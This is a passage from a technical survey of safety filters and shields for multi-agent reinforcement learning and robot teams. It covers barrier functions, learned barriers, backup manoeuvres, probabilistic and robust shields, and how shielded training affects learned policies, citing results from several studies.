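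The test also covers only the present moment. If the designer of the aisle robots doubles γ to 2, each pair requires 0.73 m/s², the reserve rises to 0.27, and the filter has a solution again. But the outer robots still need 4 m to stop and have only 3 m. The larger γ lets them use up their margin faster and only delays the filter's failure. Sah and Keshavan prove that under the standard construction, tuning such constants changes how much control effort the filter requires but never how much the robots can produce. They also show that for vehicles that can't push in every direction, there are states in which even unlimited engine power wouldn't help.

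Some conflicts arise only because of how the robots divide the required deceleration. When each robot runs its own filter, each pair must split its required deceleration, often equally. With γ = 2 in the aisle, an equal split would require robot 2 to accelerate away from both neighbours at 0.37 m/s² at the same time, which is impossible. If the outer robots each take on the full 0.73 m/s², all three filters have a solution.

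Sah and Keshavan calculate the best split at every step with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. In 160 simulated runs with vehicles of differing strength, some vehicle's filter had no solution in 51% of steps under an equal split and 6.2% under the best split, compared with 5.6% for a central filter. The best split also reduced the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24, so most of the failures in these tests came from dividing the work badly. But 15% of runs still had violations, and finding the best split requires a computer that knows the state of the whole team, although each vehicle then chooses its own action.

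### Constraints for robots that nobody planned for

All of this assumes that the filter contains the right constraints, which is a substantial assumption in a warehouse where new kinds of robots and cargo keep arriving. Wu and colleagues generate the constraints from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in the warehouse and how they are related. For example, in their ontology every drone is an aerial robot, and aerial robots must stay a certain distance from people. If someone adds a new type of drone, a logic program deduces that the same rule applies to it.

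The program also follows chains of relations. A robot that picks up a chemical becomes a carrier of hazardous cargo and must then keep both its body and the cargo away from people nearby. Such a rule could take effect when it is already too late to obey, so the robot has to delay the pickup until it has enough safety margin.

Logic alone can't determine how well a robot brakes. A heavy drone inherits every rule for drones, but if it also inherited their braking value in the barrier formula, the filter would let it approach too fast. Wu and colleagues prove that a new type can safely reuse its parent type's braking value if it can accelerate in every way the parent can. A light drone meets this condition, but a heavy drone doesn't, so it gets its own value.

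With a filter written only for the original robot types, robots in a simulated warehouse where people ignored them broke a safety rule in 89–100% of episodes with new robot types. With the ontology-based filter, they did so in 20–70% of episodes, including tests with 32 robots. Each of these violations followed a conflict between constraints that the robot could have satisfied one at a time. The median worst intrusion was 10–17% of the required distance. Training a policy together with the filter reduced the share of unsolvable steps by 18–41%.

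In these results, symbolic reasoning fixed missing and incorrect constraints, but a complete and correct set of pairwise constraints still failed in at least a fifth of episodes.

### Barriers learned from data

A barrier that covers a robot's whole neighbourhood could, in principle, detect leaky corners. Nobody can compute such a barrier exactly for large groups, so several teams have trained neural networks to approximate one.

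The best-known method is *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024). Its network takes in everything within a robot's sensing range and outputs a value for h. A neighbour's influence fades to zero at the edge of that range, so h doesn't jump when robots enter or leave it. Because the network uses only this local information, the same barrier works for any number of robots. Zhang and colleagues prove that h keeps a team of any size safe if it satisfies the barrier condition in every state and its safe set contains no collisions.

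The training data come from simulation. A state counts as safe if the current policy avoids collisions for a set number of steps, usually 32, and as unsafe if robots are already colliding. The program leaves all other states unlabelled. It then trains the network to give safe states positive values and unsafe states negative values, and to satisfy the barrier condition in between. A second network learns to imitate the filter's corrections, so the robots don't have to solve a joint optimisation problem as they move.

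GCBF+ scales far better than any other method in this field. After about three hours of training with eight robots, it controlled 1,024 in simulation. More than 80% of them never collided with anything, even though the space had become over a hundred times as crowded, but up to about 200 did crash. In less dense tests with 128 obstacles, over 98% reached their goals safely. Six real drones also swapped places 32 times without a collision.

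The theorem doesn't rule this out because its premise must hold in every state, and training checks only a sample of them. Confirming the premise would mean verifying a neural network over a continuous range of inputs, which Zhang and colleagues call "difficult, if not impossible", so nobody knows whether the proof, though correct, applies to the trained network.

In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), the same group dropped the requirement for known dynamics. Their method, DGPPO, trains a network to predict the worst safety value that a robot will encounter if all robots follow the current policy. They prove that the exact version of this prediction is a valid barrier. The policy learns to earn reward in states where it satisfies the barrier condition and to reduce the violation everywhere else.

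DGPPO kept nearly all robots safe in seven simulated tasks with three robots each, and it did about as well with five and seven robots in one of those tasks. Choi and colleagues later trained DGPPO with four drones and tested it with eight that had to cross in two lines. The drones were too close in 9.1% of recorded moments, compared with none for the layered method. The layered method had the advantage of an exact model of the drones, but the result still shows that a good safety record in one setting is weak evidence of safety in a more crowded one.

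In *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025), people write the barriers, and the network learns only to choose a driving skill and adjust constants such as γ. In five simulated road layouts with 15 to 40 vehicles, between 93% and 99% of vehicles reached their destinations without crashing or leaving the road. The best method without barriers achieved 48–85% in four layouts and 11% at a toll gate. When the researchers replaced the barrier-based filter with an ordinary controller, almost no vehicle arrived.

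Ahmad and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing safety, but they prove only that the vehicles are safe if they satisfy all the barrier constraints, not that they always can. Pairwise barriers fail when vehicles can't satisfy all the constraints at once, and some of the vehicles did fail.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims "zero-violation" safety in its abstract, but its results table lists a violation rate of 3.3%. That is much lower than the 31% for an unguarded policy, but slightly higher than the 2.3% for constrained training with MACPO. It isn't clear what these percentages count, because the stated definition of the violation rate doesn't match the numbers in the table. The design also makes a guarantee unlikely. A network learns to imitate a filter's corrections and adds its predicted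 correction to the policy's action, but nothing then checks whether the resulting action is safe.

### Keeping an emergency stop in reserve

Model predictive shielding uses a backup manoeuvre instead of barrier functions. The designer chooses the manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. Before each step, the guard simulates the robots taking their proposed actions for one step and then switching to the backup. If the simulation ends with every robot safely at rest, the guard allows the proposed actions. Otherwise, the robots start the backup immediately.

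Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019) extended this idea to teams in *MAMPS* and proved that it keeps the team safe whatever the learned policy does. The proof is again by induction. The guard approves a step only if the backup will still work afterwards, so whenever it rejects a step, the previous check has shown that the backup is safe. The guarantee depends on an accurate simulation and on every robot carrying out its part.

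The backup check simulates the whole team, so it catches failures that the pairwise filter misses. Suppose robots 1 and 3 are each 5 m from robot 2 and moving toward it at 2 m/s. They have 2 m to spare on each side and need exactly 2 m to stop. With γ = 1, the pairwise filter has them brake at only 0.59 m/s², after which even full braking would be too late. The backup check would find that any delay makes the emergency stop fail, so both robots would brake fully and immediately.

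The check also takes little computation. For 100 robots, the guard has to simulate one manoeuvre and compare 4,950 pairs of paths, whereas computing an exact barrier for the whole group is infeasible. But the guard rejects any state from which the chosen backup fails, even if the robots could have swerved around each other.

In tests for *GCBF+*, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with a pairwise filter that made a robot brake as hard as possible whenever its constraints had no solution. Nearly all the robots using the filter stayed safe, and the researchers suspect that the few collisions happened because it acted at intervals instead of continuously. But as the space filled up, many robots spent their time braking and never reached their goals. Winged air taxis can't stop in midair, so they would need a backup such as flying in circles, with enough empty airspace around each vehicle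 to complete the turn.

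## What remains of the guarantee when the model or the sensors are wrong?

An emergency stop protects a team only if the robots brake as the simulation predicts. A shield's theorem also depends on premises such as a correct model and correct labels. When a premise fails, designers can often fall back on a weaker guarantee, which usually limits the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

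### Random outcomes

If a cart's brakes might fail at any step, a worst-case shield never lets it move. A probabilistic shield can let it move, because it permits any action whose risk is at or below a threshold. It often measures that risk over a limited number of steps, called the horizon.

A shield can miss a danger completely if its horizon is too short. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with two roads, each 100 steps long. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but risks leading to an unsafe state. With a threshold of 5% and a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, agents learned to take the risky road, and 40.1% of their episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, they took the safe road, and 0.0% of episodes were unsafe.

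Because the shield judges each action separately, the total risk can exceed the threshold even with a long horizon, as in the earlier four-step example. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study this problem in Markov decision processes (MDPs), the single-agent version of the Markov game. In one of their examples, an agent passes three hazards, each of which causes failure with probability 0.1. It can avoid the first two but not the third, and the total risk must stay below 0.2. The total risk is 0.19 if the agent accepts one avoidable hazard and 0.271 if it accepts both. The second hazard is therefore acceptable only if the agent avoided the first, and a shield can't determine that from the present state alone.

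Giving the shield a memory solves that problem but leaves a harder one. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability. Each side offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side meets this limit, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always fails. When the agent proposes the fatal action on the left, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right. If the shield permits the fatal action on both sides, it lets through the policy that always fails, but if it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

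Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. With a limit of 0, an ordinary shield does both.

Their shield determines in advance where risk is acceptable. It starts by permitting only the safest actions, then tests further choices from logs of an agent's behaviour, one at a time. It adds a choice only if the worst policy it would then permit still meets the total risk limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up part of the limit that a better one needed.

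In one test, an agent had to serve as many requests as possible before a battery ran out. Without a shield, its probability of failure was 47.9%. The table shows its probability of failure with three kinds of shield and, in brackets, the share of its actions that each shield allowed.

| Limit on total risk | Worst-case shield | Shield that judges each action separately | New shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
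| 1% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 1.0% (79%) |
| 5% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| 20% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 9.7% (91%) |

Judging each action separately had no effect here. The new shield stayed within every limit, although at 1% it allowed hardly more than the worst-case shield.

The new shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between episodes. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that grows during an episode can exceed the limit even if each version is safe. For the same reason, a team should switch contracts only between episodes.

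### How small risks add up

Suppose a shield keeps each agent's risk at 0.1% per run. If 100 agents have independent risks, the chance of at least one violation in a run is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

and over ten runs it is about 63%. To keep the whole team's risk at 0.1% per run, each agent's risk would have to be about 0.001%.

Agents that share an aisle, a map or a software version don't fail independently. If each of 100 agents has a 0.1% risk of a violation per run, the chance of at least one violation still can't exceed the sum of those risks, which is 10%. It can be much lower if the failures have a common cause, but then many agents fail together. If all 100 rely on the same map and it is wrong in one run in a thousand, that run may bring a hundred violations. The 10% bound also requires each agent's risk to stay at 0.1% whatever the others do, and a risk measured among cautious teammates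 may not apply among hurried ones.

Risk also adds up over time. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove a bound for an agent that perceives its state perfectly. If every permitted action has a risk of at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n, provided the agent starts safely and the shield always leaves it at least one action. The strictest shield in their experiments used λ = 10%, for which the bound over 30 steps is 96%. The true risk may be far lower, but a bound that high is almost no guarantee. A longer horizon may help in a particular system, but it doesn't improve the general bound.

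### Unknown dynamics

These calculations use exact probabilities, which must be measured. The obvious method is to count how often each outcome occurs and treat the observed frequency as the true probability. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead calculate a range for each probability and build a shield that is safe for every model within those ranges.

If a cart's brakes work in all 1,000 trials, their true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. A shield based on the observed rate of zero would treat the brakes as perfect, while a robust shield uses the highest rate in the range. Its model still includes an opponent, but the opponent can no longer make the brakes fail every time, so the cart can move if the total risk is acceptable.

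A model contains many transition probabilities, and the ranges estimated for them all have to be right at the same time. For 95% confidence in 5,000 ranges together, each one needs 99.999% confidence, which makes the ranges wider. Sampling also can't prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer has to list the possible transitions or assume that each has at least some minimum probability.

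The robust shield treats the permitted risk as a budget. With each action, the agent proposes a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these budgets, under the worst model in the set, doesn't exceed the current budget. In the left-or-right example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The shield then permits the fatal action only on the left.

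This gets around the problem that Heck and colleagues identified, because the agent commits itself before chance decides which way it goes. Under mild assumptions, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove that every policy their shield permits is safe for all the models in the set, and that for every safe policy, the shield permits one that earns as much reward, or almost as much if the program only approximates the risks. If the ranges come from samples, the safety guarantee holds for the real system with the chosen confidence.

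The researchers tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and the game *Pacman*, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could compute them, but with too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required level with small or moderate samples, even though their agents often earned high rewards. The proof is stronger evidence than these measured safety rates, which come from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs.

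Teams would need far more data. On the 50-cell map from earlier, two agents have 62,500 combinations of state and joint action, so collecting a thousand samples of each would take 62.5 million samples. Three agents would need nearly 16 billion. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave games between several agents to future work.

### Learning the model while acting

The robust shields relied on a simulator in which the program could try any action in any state without harm. A robot that learns from its own experience takes real risks, so Brorholt and colleagues propose an adaptive shield for this case. It starts with a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities. As the agent trains, the program records what happens, and every 1,000 episodes it updates its ranges and computes a new shield.

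Suppose an action's risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield permits it. Blocking is more cautious, but an agent that never takes the action collects no data about it, so the range never narrows and the action may stay blocked forever, even if its true risk is below 20%.

To avoid this, the agent picks a random action in 5% of its training steps, and the shield doesn't check these actions. When the researchers restricted random actions to those the shield allowed, agents missed better routes in two of the five test tasks. Unchecked exploration therefore has a benefit, but it violates the assumption that the shield checks every action.

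The trade-off between safety and reward was clearest in a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not fall in. The table gives averages for the final policies over 100 training runs per setting.

| Horizon | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 steps | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 50 steps | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 steps | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 1.2 | 1.5% |

Updating the shield more often didn't reliably make agents safer. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 8.2% to 0.0% near the gravity well but rose from 4.0% to 9.7% in a task where an ant has to walk around a predator.

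The threshold isn't a firm limit either. In an aircraft task with a 5% threshold, the final policies were unsafe in about 8% of episodes. When no action meets the threshold, this shield permits any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available. Robust shields also did worse than optimistic ones in this task. Brorholt and colleagues explain that an agent may find a mediocre route early and collect most of its data there. The robust shield then rates the other routes as riskier because the agent has explored them less, so it keeps the agent on the mediocre one.

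### Wrong labels and hidden states

A shield with a perfect model can still fail if it receives the wrong state. Scarbro and colleagues study a system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network sorts each image into one of 15 states, which combine five sideways positions with three headings. If the network mistakes left for right, the shield may permit the wrong turn.

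Their shield uses conformal prediction, which replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible states. The designer first runs the network on calibration images whose true states are known and finds a score that the true state reaches in, say, 95% of cases. For a new image, the set contains every state that reaches this score. The conformal shield permits an action only if an ordinary shield would permit it in every state in the set.

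The 95% figure applies to new images from the same distribution as the calibration images, but a shielded aircraft spends its time in different positions from the agent that collected the calibration data. Even without this mismatch, the intended guarantee would cover only one step. With 95% probability, the chosen action would leave some way to keep the later risk low, assuming perfect perception from then on. Because of the mismatch, Scarbro and colleagues haven't proved this one-step guarantee, and they leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work. In their simulations, the conformal shield generally made failures less likely, but it could also leave the aircraft stuck with no permitted action.

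*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids the mismatch by measuring the network's errors separately for each true state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which the agent can't see the state directly.) How often the network mistakes left for right doesn't depend on how often the aircraft is on the left, so these error rates stay valid when the policy changes. The method gives each rate a range and uses the whole history of actions and the network's labels to work out where the aircraft might be.

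Suppose there are two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then reports a label that it gives 70–90% of the time in state 1 and 20–40% of the time in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state 1 is at least

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and at most 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, it blocks the action. A shield that used the middle of each range would get 0.73 and permit it.

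If the true error rates lie within the ranges, this method guarantees that a whole run of H steps stays safe with probability at least (βγ)^H. β is the probability of being safe that the shield requires of an action, and γ is the lowest probability that a safe action keeps the system in its safe set. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. Raising it to 99% would require β to be about 0.9995, and the shield would then block far more actions.

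The table shows results for the taxiing task over 200 runs of 20 steps, with each shield at the setting that gave the fewest failures.

| What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest label, single estimates | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Full history, single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Full history, ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The ranges helped, but the aircraft still failed in a quarter of runs. In a separate comparison with different perception data, a conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the shield with ranges failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

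A shield can also ignore likelihoods and consider every possible state, as Yang and Yoshida's team shields do. This preserves a hard guarantee as long as the list of possible states is complete. Scarbro and Mangal tested a shield of this kind, designed by Carr and colleagues, and it blocked nearly every taxiing run from the start. The shield treated a state with a 0.01% probability the same as one with a 49% probability, so the list always included states that required conflicting actions.

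In a pole-balancing task, where each label almost identifies the state, 97–99% of runs finished safely with every shield the researchers could run. Better sensors can therefore matter more than a better shield. The shield with ranges was too slow even for this task's 82 states, and two agents on the 50-cell map already have 2,500 joint states.

### A system that changes

A model that was correct at first can become wrong as brakes wear out or a vehicle takes on a heavier load. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested this with a simulated vehicle that drives to a goal among ten obstacles. The shield keeps the distance to each obstacle at or above the stopping distance

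m·v² / (2F)

where m is the mass, v is the speed towards the obstacle and F is the braking force. The researchers trained five policies with m = 1 and F = 2, then changed the vehicle without telling the shield. At a speed of 2, the original vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop. If its braking force falls to 0.5, it needs 4, but the outdated shield still reserves only 1.

Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle was heavier. Updating the numbers in the shield eliminated them in every setting, over 100 episodes per policy, without retraining the policies. The theorem predicts this because its guarantee does not depend on the policy. Retraining improved performance in some settings but often made little difference.

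The repair was easy because the software could read the new mass and braking force from the simulation. With a real vehicle, somebody has to notice the change first. The alternative is to assume from the start that the brakes are as weak as they will ever be. That assumption stays valid as the brakes wear, but the vehicle keeps unnecessarily long distances while they are new.

### Teammates that keep learning

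In a team, the other agents' behavior may change much faster than a brake's performance does. When an agent trains alone, its new policy takes it to different states, but each action in a given state still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so ranges measured earlier remain valid. When a teammate trains, those probabilities change, and the earlier ranges may no longer be valid.

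In the earlier example, robot A enters a narrow aisle because robot B always waits at the far end. Suppose B has waited in all 1,000 of their encounters. At 95% confidence, B fails to wait at most 0.3% of the time, so a robust shield with a threshold of 1% lets A enter. Then B learns that waiting reduces its reward and starts to enter one time in five, which raises A's real risk to 20%. The original calculation was correct, but its confidence level accounts only for sampling error and holds only while B's behavior stays the same. More data from before the change would only have given a more precise estimate of how B used to behave.

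Limiting how fast B changes would help a little. Suppose each update shifts at most 0.001 of B's probability from some actions to others in any state. In a 20-step encounter, each update can then raise the chance of a collision by at most 20 × 0.001, or two percentage points. That increase is more than six times the original estimate of 0.3%, and after 50 updates the limit reaches 100 points, which allows any collision probability.

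A's shield could instead make assumptions that don't depend on B's current policy:

| Assumption about B | When A may enter | What would make the assumption false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B can make any move its motors allow | Only when B is too far away to reach A | A change to B's motors |
| B obeys a mask that makes it wait | Whenever the mask holds B back | B ignoring its mask |
| B acts as it did in the last 1,000 encounters | Almost always | B's next update |

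The worst-case assumption remains valid throughout training, but it can make a task impossible, as it did for the runner in Pressure Plate. A promise enforced by B's mask is less restrictive and also remains valid, because the mask limits B's actions even as its policy changes. Statistical assumptions are more suitable once B has stopped learning, as when the cars in a line train one after another and then keep their policies fixed, and the data must come from B's final policy.

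### Learning the shield itself

The shields of Melcer and colleagues learn which joint actions cause a violation in each state, so they don't need a model of the teammates' policies. Two robots that step into the same cell collide whatever their policies are, so what the shields have learned still holds when a teammate changes its policy.

For each agent i, a network gives every action a score F_i between 0 and 1, and the agent's mask contains the actions that score above 0.5. Another network, D, scores joint actions. During training, the program combines them into one team score:

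F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), min over i of F_i(s, a_i))

It trains this score towards 1 for joint actions that turned out to be safe and towards almost 0 for those that caused a violation.

For example, the two carts at gap 2 crash if both hold their speed, so the team score for "both hold" has to be close to 0. The formula then forces at least one cart's score for "hold" close to 0 too. Suppose this is the right cart, so its mask leaves out "hold". But the pair "left brakes, right holds" is safe and needs a team score of 1, which the networks can only produce with D. An extra training term discourages solutions in which D alone accounts for every safe pair, because the masks could then shrink to one action each.

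The design also rescales the scores so that every agent's best action gets a 1, so no mask is ever empty. If the team score is correct for every state and joint action, the masks are provably safe. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of a neural network, which needs examples of violations to learn to recognize them. The network is also likely to be least reliable in states that the agents have rarely visited, and a changing policy can lead them there. Melcer and colleagues report that their shields significantly reduced violations in a grid-navigation task and a cooking game, while the agents kept most of their reward.

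The method assumes that every agent sees the full state and that every state has a safe joint action. The second assumption excludes vehicles with momentum. A cart at gap 1 and speed 2 will crash whatever it does, and a network trained only on immediate violations wouldn't have kept it from reaching that state.

Learning the shield and the policy together also adds a source of instability. Training can lead a policy to put nearly all its probability on one action, and Melcer and colleagues saw cases in which that action was about 10^200 times as likely as the next choice. If the shield then learned that this action was unsafe and blocked it, the agent had to take one with almost no probability, and the next update was so large that it caused numerical errors. They therefore changed the training to limit the ratio between the probabilities of the most and least likely actions to roughly 500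 million to one.

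## What does training behind a guard teach the policy?

A fixed shield still influences training because it determines which experiences the policy gets. The policy may learn to avoid danger by itself, or it may learn to behave as if the shield will always be there. One way to find out is to train some policies with a shield and some without, then test them all without one.

### Taking the shield away

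In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind with a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before its opponent finishes eating its own, or by cutting the opponent off and making it crash. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. Only one snake was learning, while the other followed an already trained policy.

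While the learning snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing. This risk is the lowest collision probability the snake could achieve over the next 15 steps, according to a model of the opponent's habits. The shield then blocks every exit whose risk exceeds a threshold. If all of them exceed it, the shield leaves only the safest one open.

The agents trained with Q-learning and usually picked the action with the highest predicted reward. They got 10 points per apple, 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. Two of the four agents trained behind an "informed" shield, which also took away 100 points for each action it blocked. After 270,000 training steps, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

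| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield, 1% risk threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, 1% risk threshold | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, 50% risk threshold | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four policies did equally well. Their win totals differed by at most 19, which is about what chance would produce among equally good policies. With the shield off, the policy trained without one had 43 fewer wins, while the other three had between 143 and 208 fewer.

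During training, by contrast, all the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one, so anyone who looked only at the training curves would have picked the wrong policy to run without a shield. The table seems to compare a single trained policy per row, so some of the difference could come from luck in training. But the same ordering appeared in a second version of the game, with another map and different rewards, where the policies trained without a shield also had the fewest collisions once the shield was off.

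All three shielded agents also played differently, concentrating on cutting off the opponent instead of collecting apples. The incentive came from the rewards, which Könighofer and colleagues had designed to encourage this risky tactic. In the second version, where cutting off the opponent earned nothing, the agent kept its distance. But the shield probably made the tactic easier to learn, because a shielded snake can practise close to its opponent with almost none of the crashes an unshielded one would suffer. The tactic then remains part of the policy after the shield is removed.

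### Why a blocked action teaches so little

In the earlier cart example, the shield lets the cart accelerate at a gap of 4 and a speed of 1, and the cart earns a reward for making progress. At a gap of 3, the shield masks the same action because it would lead to a crash. The cart therefore never accelerates there, and its training data contain no example of the crash. A neural network handles such missing cases by generalising from similar states. The most similar state is the one with a gap of 4, where accelerating earned a reward, so without the mask the cart may well accelerate at a gap of 3 too.

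A learner that stores its predictions in a table has a related problem. If every prediction starts at 0 and the learner loses one point at each step, the predictions for permitted actions soon become negative. The prediction for a blocked action stays at 0, so that action looks like the best choice.

If the guard replaces actions instead of masking them, the learner sees the outcome of the replacement rather than of the action it proposed. For example, if a cart proposes to accelerate and the guard makes it brake, the cart learns that proposing to accelerate ends in a safe stop.

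Informed shields should fix this by penalising every blocked action, but in *Snake* the stricter informed shield closed less than half of the gap between ordinary shielded training and unshielded training. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes too early. An unshielded snake loses points for the move that kills it, while an informed shield penalises a choice that might lead to a collision several moves later. This may make it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

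The size of the penalty may also mislead the agent. Without a shield, a snake that chooses an exit with a 2% risk of a collision loses about 2 points on average, since a lost game deducts 100. With a threshold of 1%, the informed shield deducts the full 100 points for that choice, as much as for certain death. The snake also can't learn from a penalty at the crossing what the last few moves before a crash look like, and it needs good judgement in those moves once the shield is removed.

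### When different proposals get the same correction

A further problem for drones and other robots with continuous actions is that a safety filter can give different proposed actions the same outcome. Suppose a robot can safely accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s², and its filter replaces any higher value with the nearest safe one. Proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 m/s² all become 0.5, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

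Aliasing matters because most learning algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy by small steps. If the best acceleration is 0.3 and the policy proposes 2, a slightly lower proposal changes nothing, because the filter replaces both with the same safe action. The learner therefore gets no signal to move towards 0.3. With two or more controls, the filter removes only differences at right angles to the edge of the safe set, so the policy can still improve by moving along the edge. At a corner of the safe set, where several limits apply at once, small changes to the proposal in any direction may have no effect on the executed action.

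Designers can fit the filter into training in two ways, and aliasing affects them differently. Both use a critic, a second network that predicts future reward and provides the direction in which to adjust the policy's actions.

One option is to treat the filter as part of the environment. The critic then learns to estimate the value of the robot's proposals, without any input showing that they are corrected. A perfect critic would give every proposal above 0.5 the same value, so its slope there would be zero and the policy would stay where it is. Real critics are imprecise and tend to smooth out the bend at 0.5, which can leave enough slope to move the policy back toward 0.5. A more accurate critic can therefore make the policy more likely to get stuck.

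The other option is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic then judges only the actions that the robot carries out, and training computes how each proposal affects the executed action. By the chain rule, the learning signal is

(change in value per change in executed action) × (change in executed action per change in proposal)

The executed action is the same for all proposals above 0.5, so the second factor is exactly zero there. The product is therefore also zero, even if the critic is inaccurate.

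Markgraf and colleagues prove that both options have the same best achievable reward. For some algorithms that pick actions at random and predict only the value of states, the two options produce identical updates. The options differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in a given state.

### Putting the missing signal back

The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

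penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed action)²

A proposal of 2 now receives a larger penalty than a proposal of 1, which pushes the policy back towards the safe range. The designer has to choose the weight w.

For a filter inside the policy, researchers often add the same distance directly to the training loss. This pulls each unsafe proposal only as far as the edge of the safe set, where the added term becomes zero. If the policy proposes 2, the safe set ends at 0.5 and the best action is 0.3, the term helps move the proposal to 0.5, and the critic has to move it from there to 0.3. The term also covers only the present step. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties, which can steer the policy away from situations where the filter will soon have to intervene.

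They compared these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point-like robot around obstacles, and running a house's battery and heat pump. The table gives average returns for a deterministic algorithm, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result from four choices of w.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance term | With penalty critic |
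| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| House energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter inside the policy did clearly worse than the filter in the environment on the three harder tasks, and several of its training runs never converged. This fits the theory, since only the filter in the environment can benefit from an imprecise critic. With a remedy, the filter inside the policy did as well or better. But picking the best of four weights after seeing the results makes every remedy look better than it is, and returns varied a lot between runs. Passing gradients through the filter also made training 3 to 12 times slower.

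With the filter in the environment, adding a penalty helped on two tasks and hurt on the other two, even at its best weight. A designer who can't try several weights might reasonably start with the filter in the environment and no penalty, which Markgraf and colleagues describe as a strong baseline.

### Corrections that keep proposals apart

Aliasing comes from choosing the nearest safe action, so another way to avoid it is to use a ray mask, which shrinks the whole range of possible actions towards the centre of the safe range. If a robot can choose any value from −1 to 1, but only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe, the ray mask halves every proposal, so 1 becomes 0.5 and 0.8 becomes 0.4. Different proposals stay different, so the learning signal gets weaker but doesn't vanish. But the mask also changes safe proposals, for example from 0.4 to 0.2.

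*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) compared this with projection to the nearest safe action. Its main learning algorithm computes gradients through the simulator, so a correction that destroys gradients should badly impair training. The table gives the algorithm's average returns, excluding training runs that failed to converge. "Stuck" is the number of those runs out of ten.

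| Task | No guard | Projection | Ray mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −8 (1 stuck) | −8 (2 stuck) | −8 (0 stuck) |
| Quadrotor | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| House energy | −114,164 (1 stuck) | −89,167 | −8,793 |

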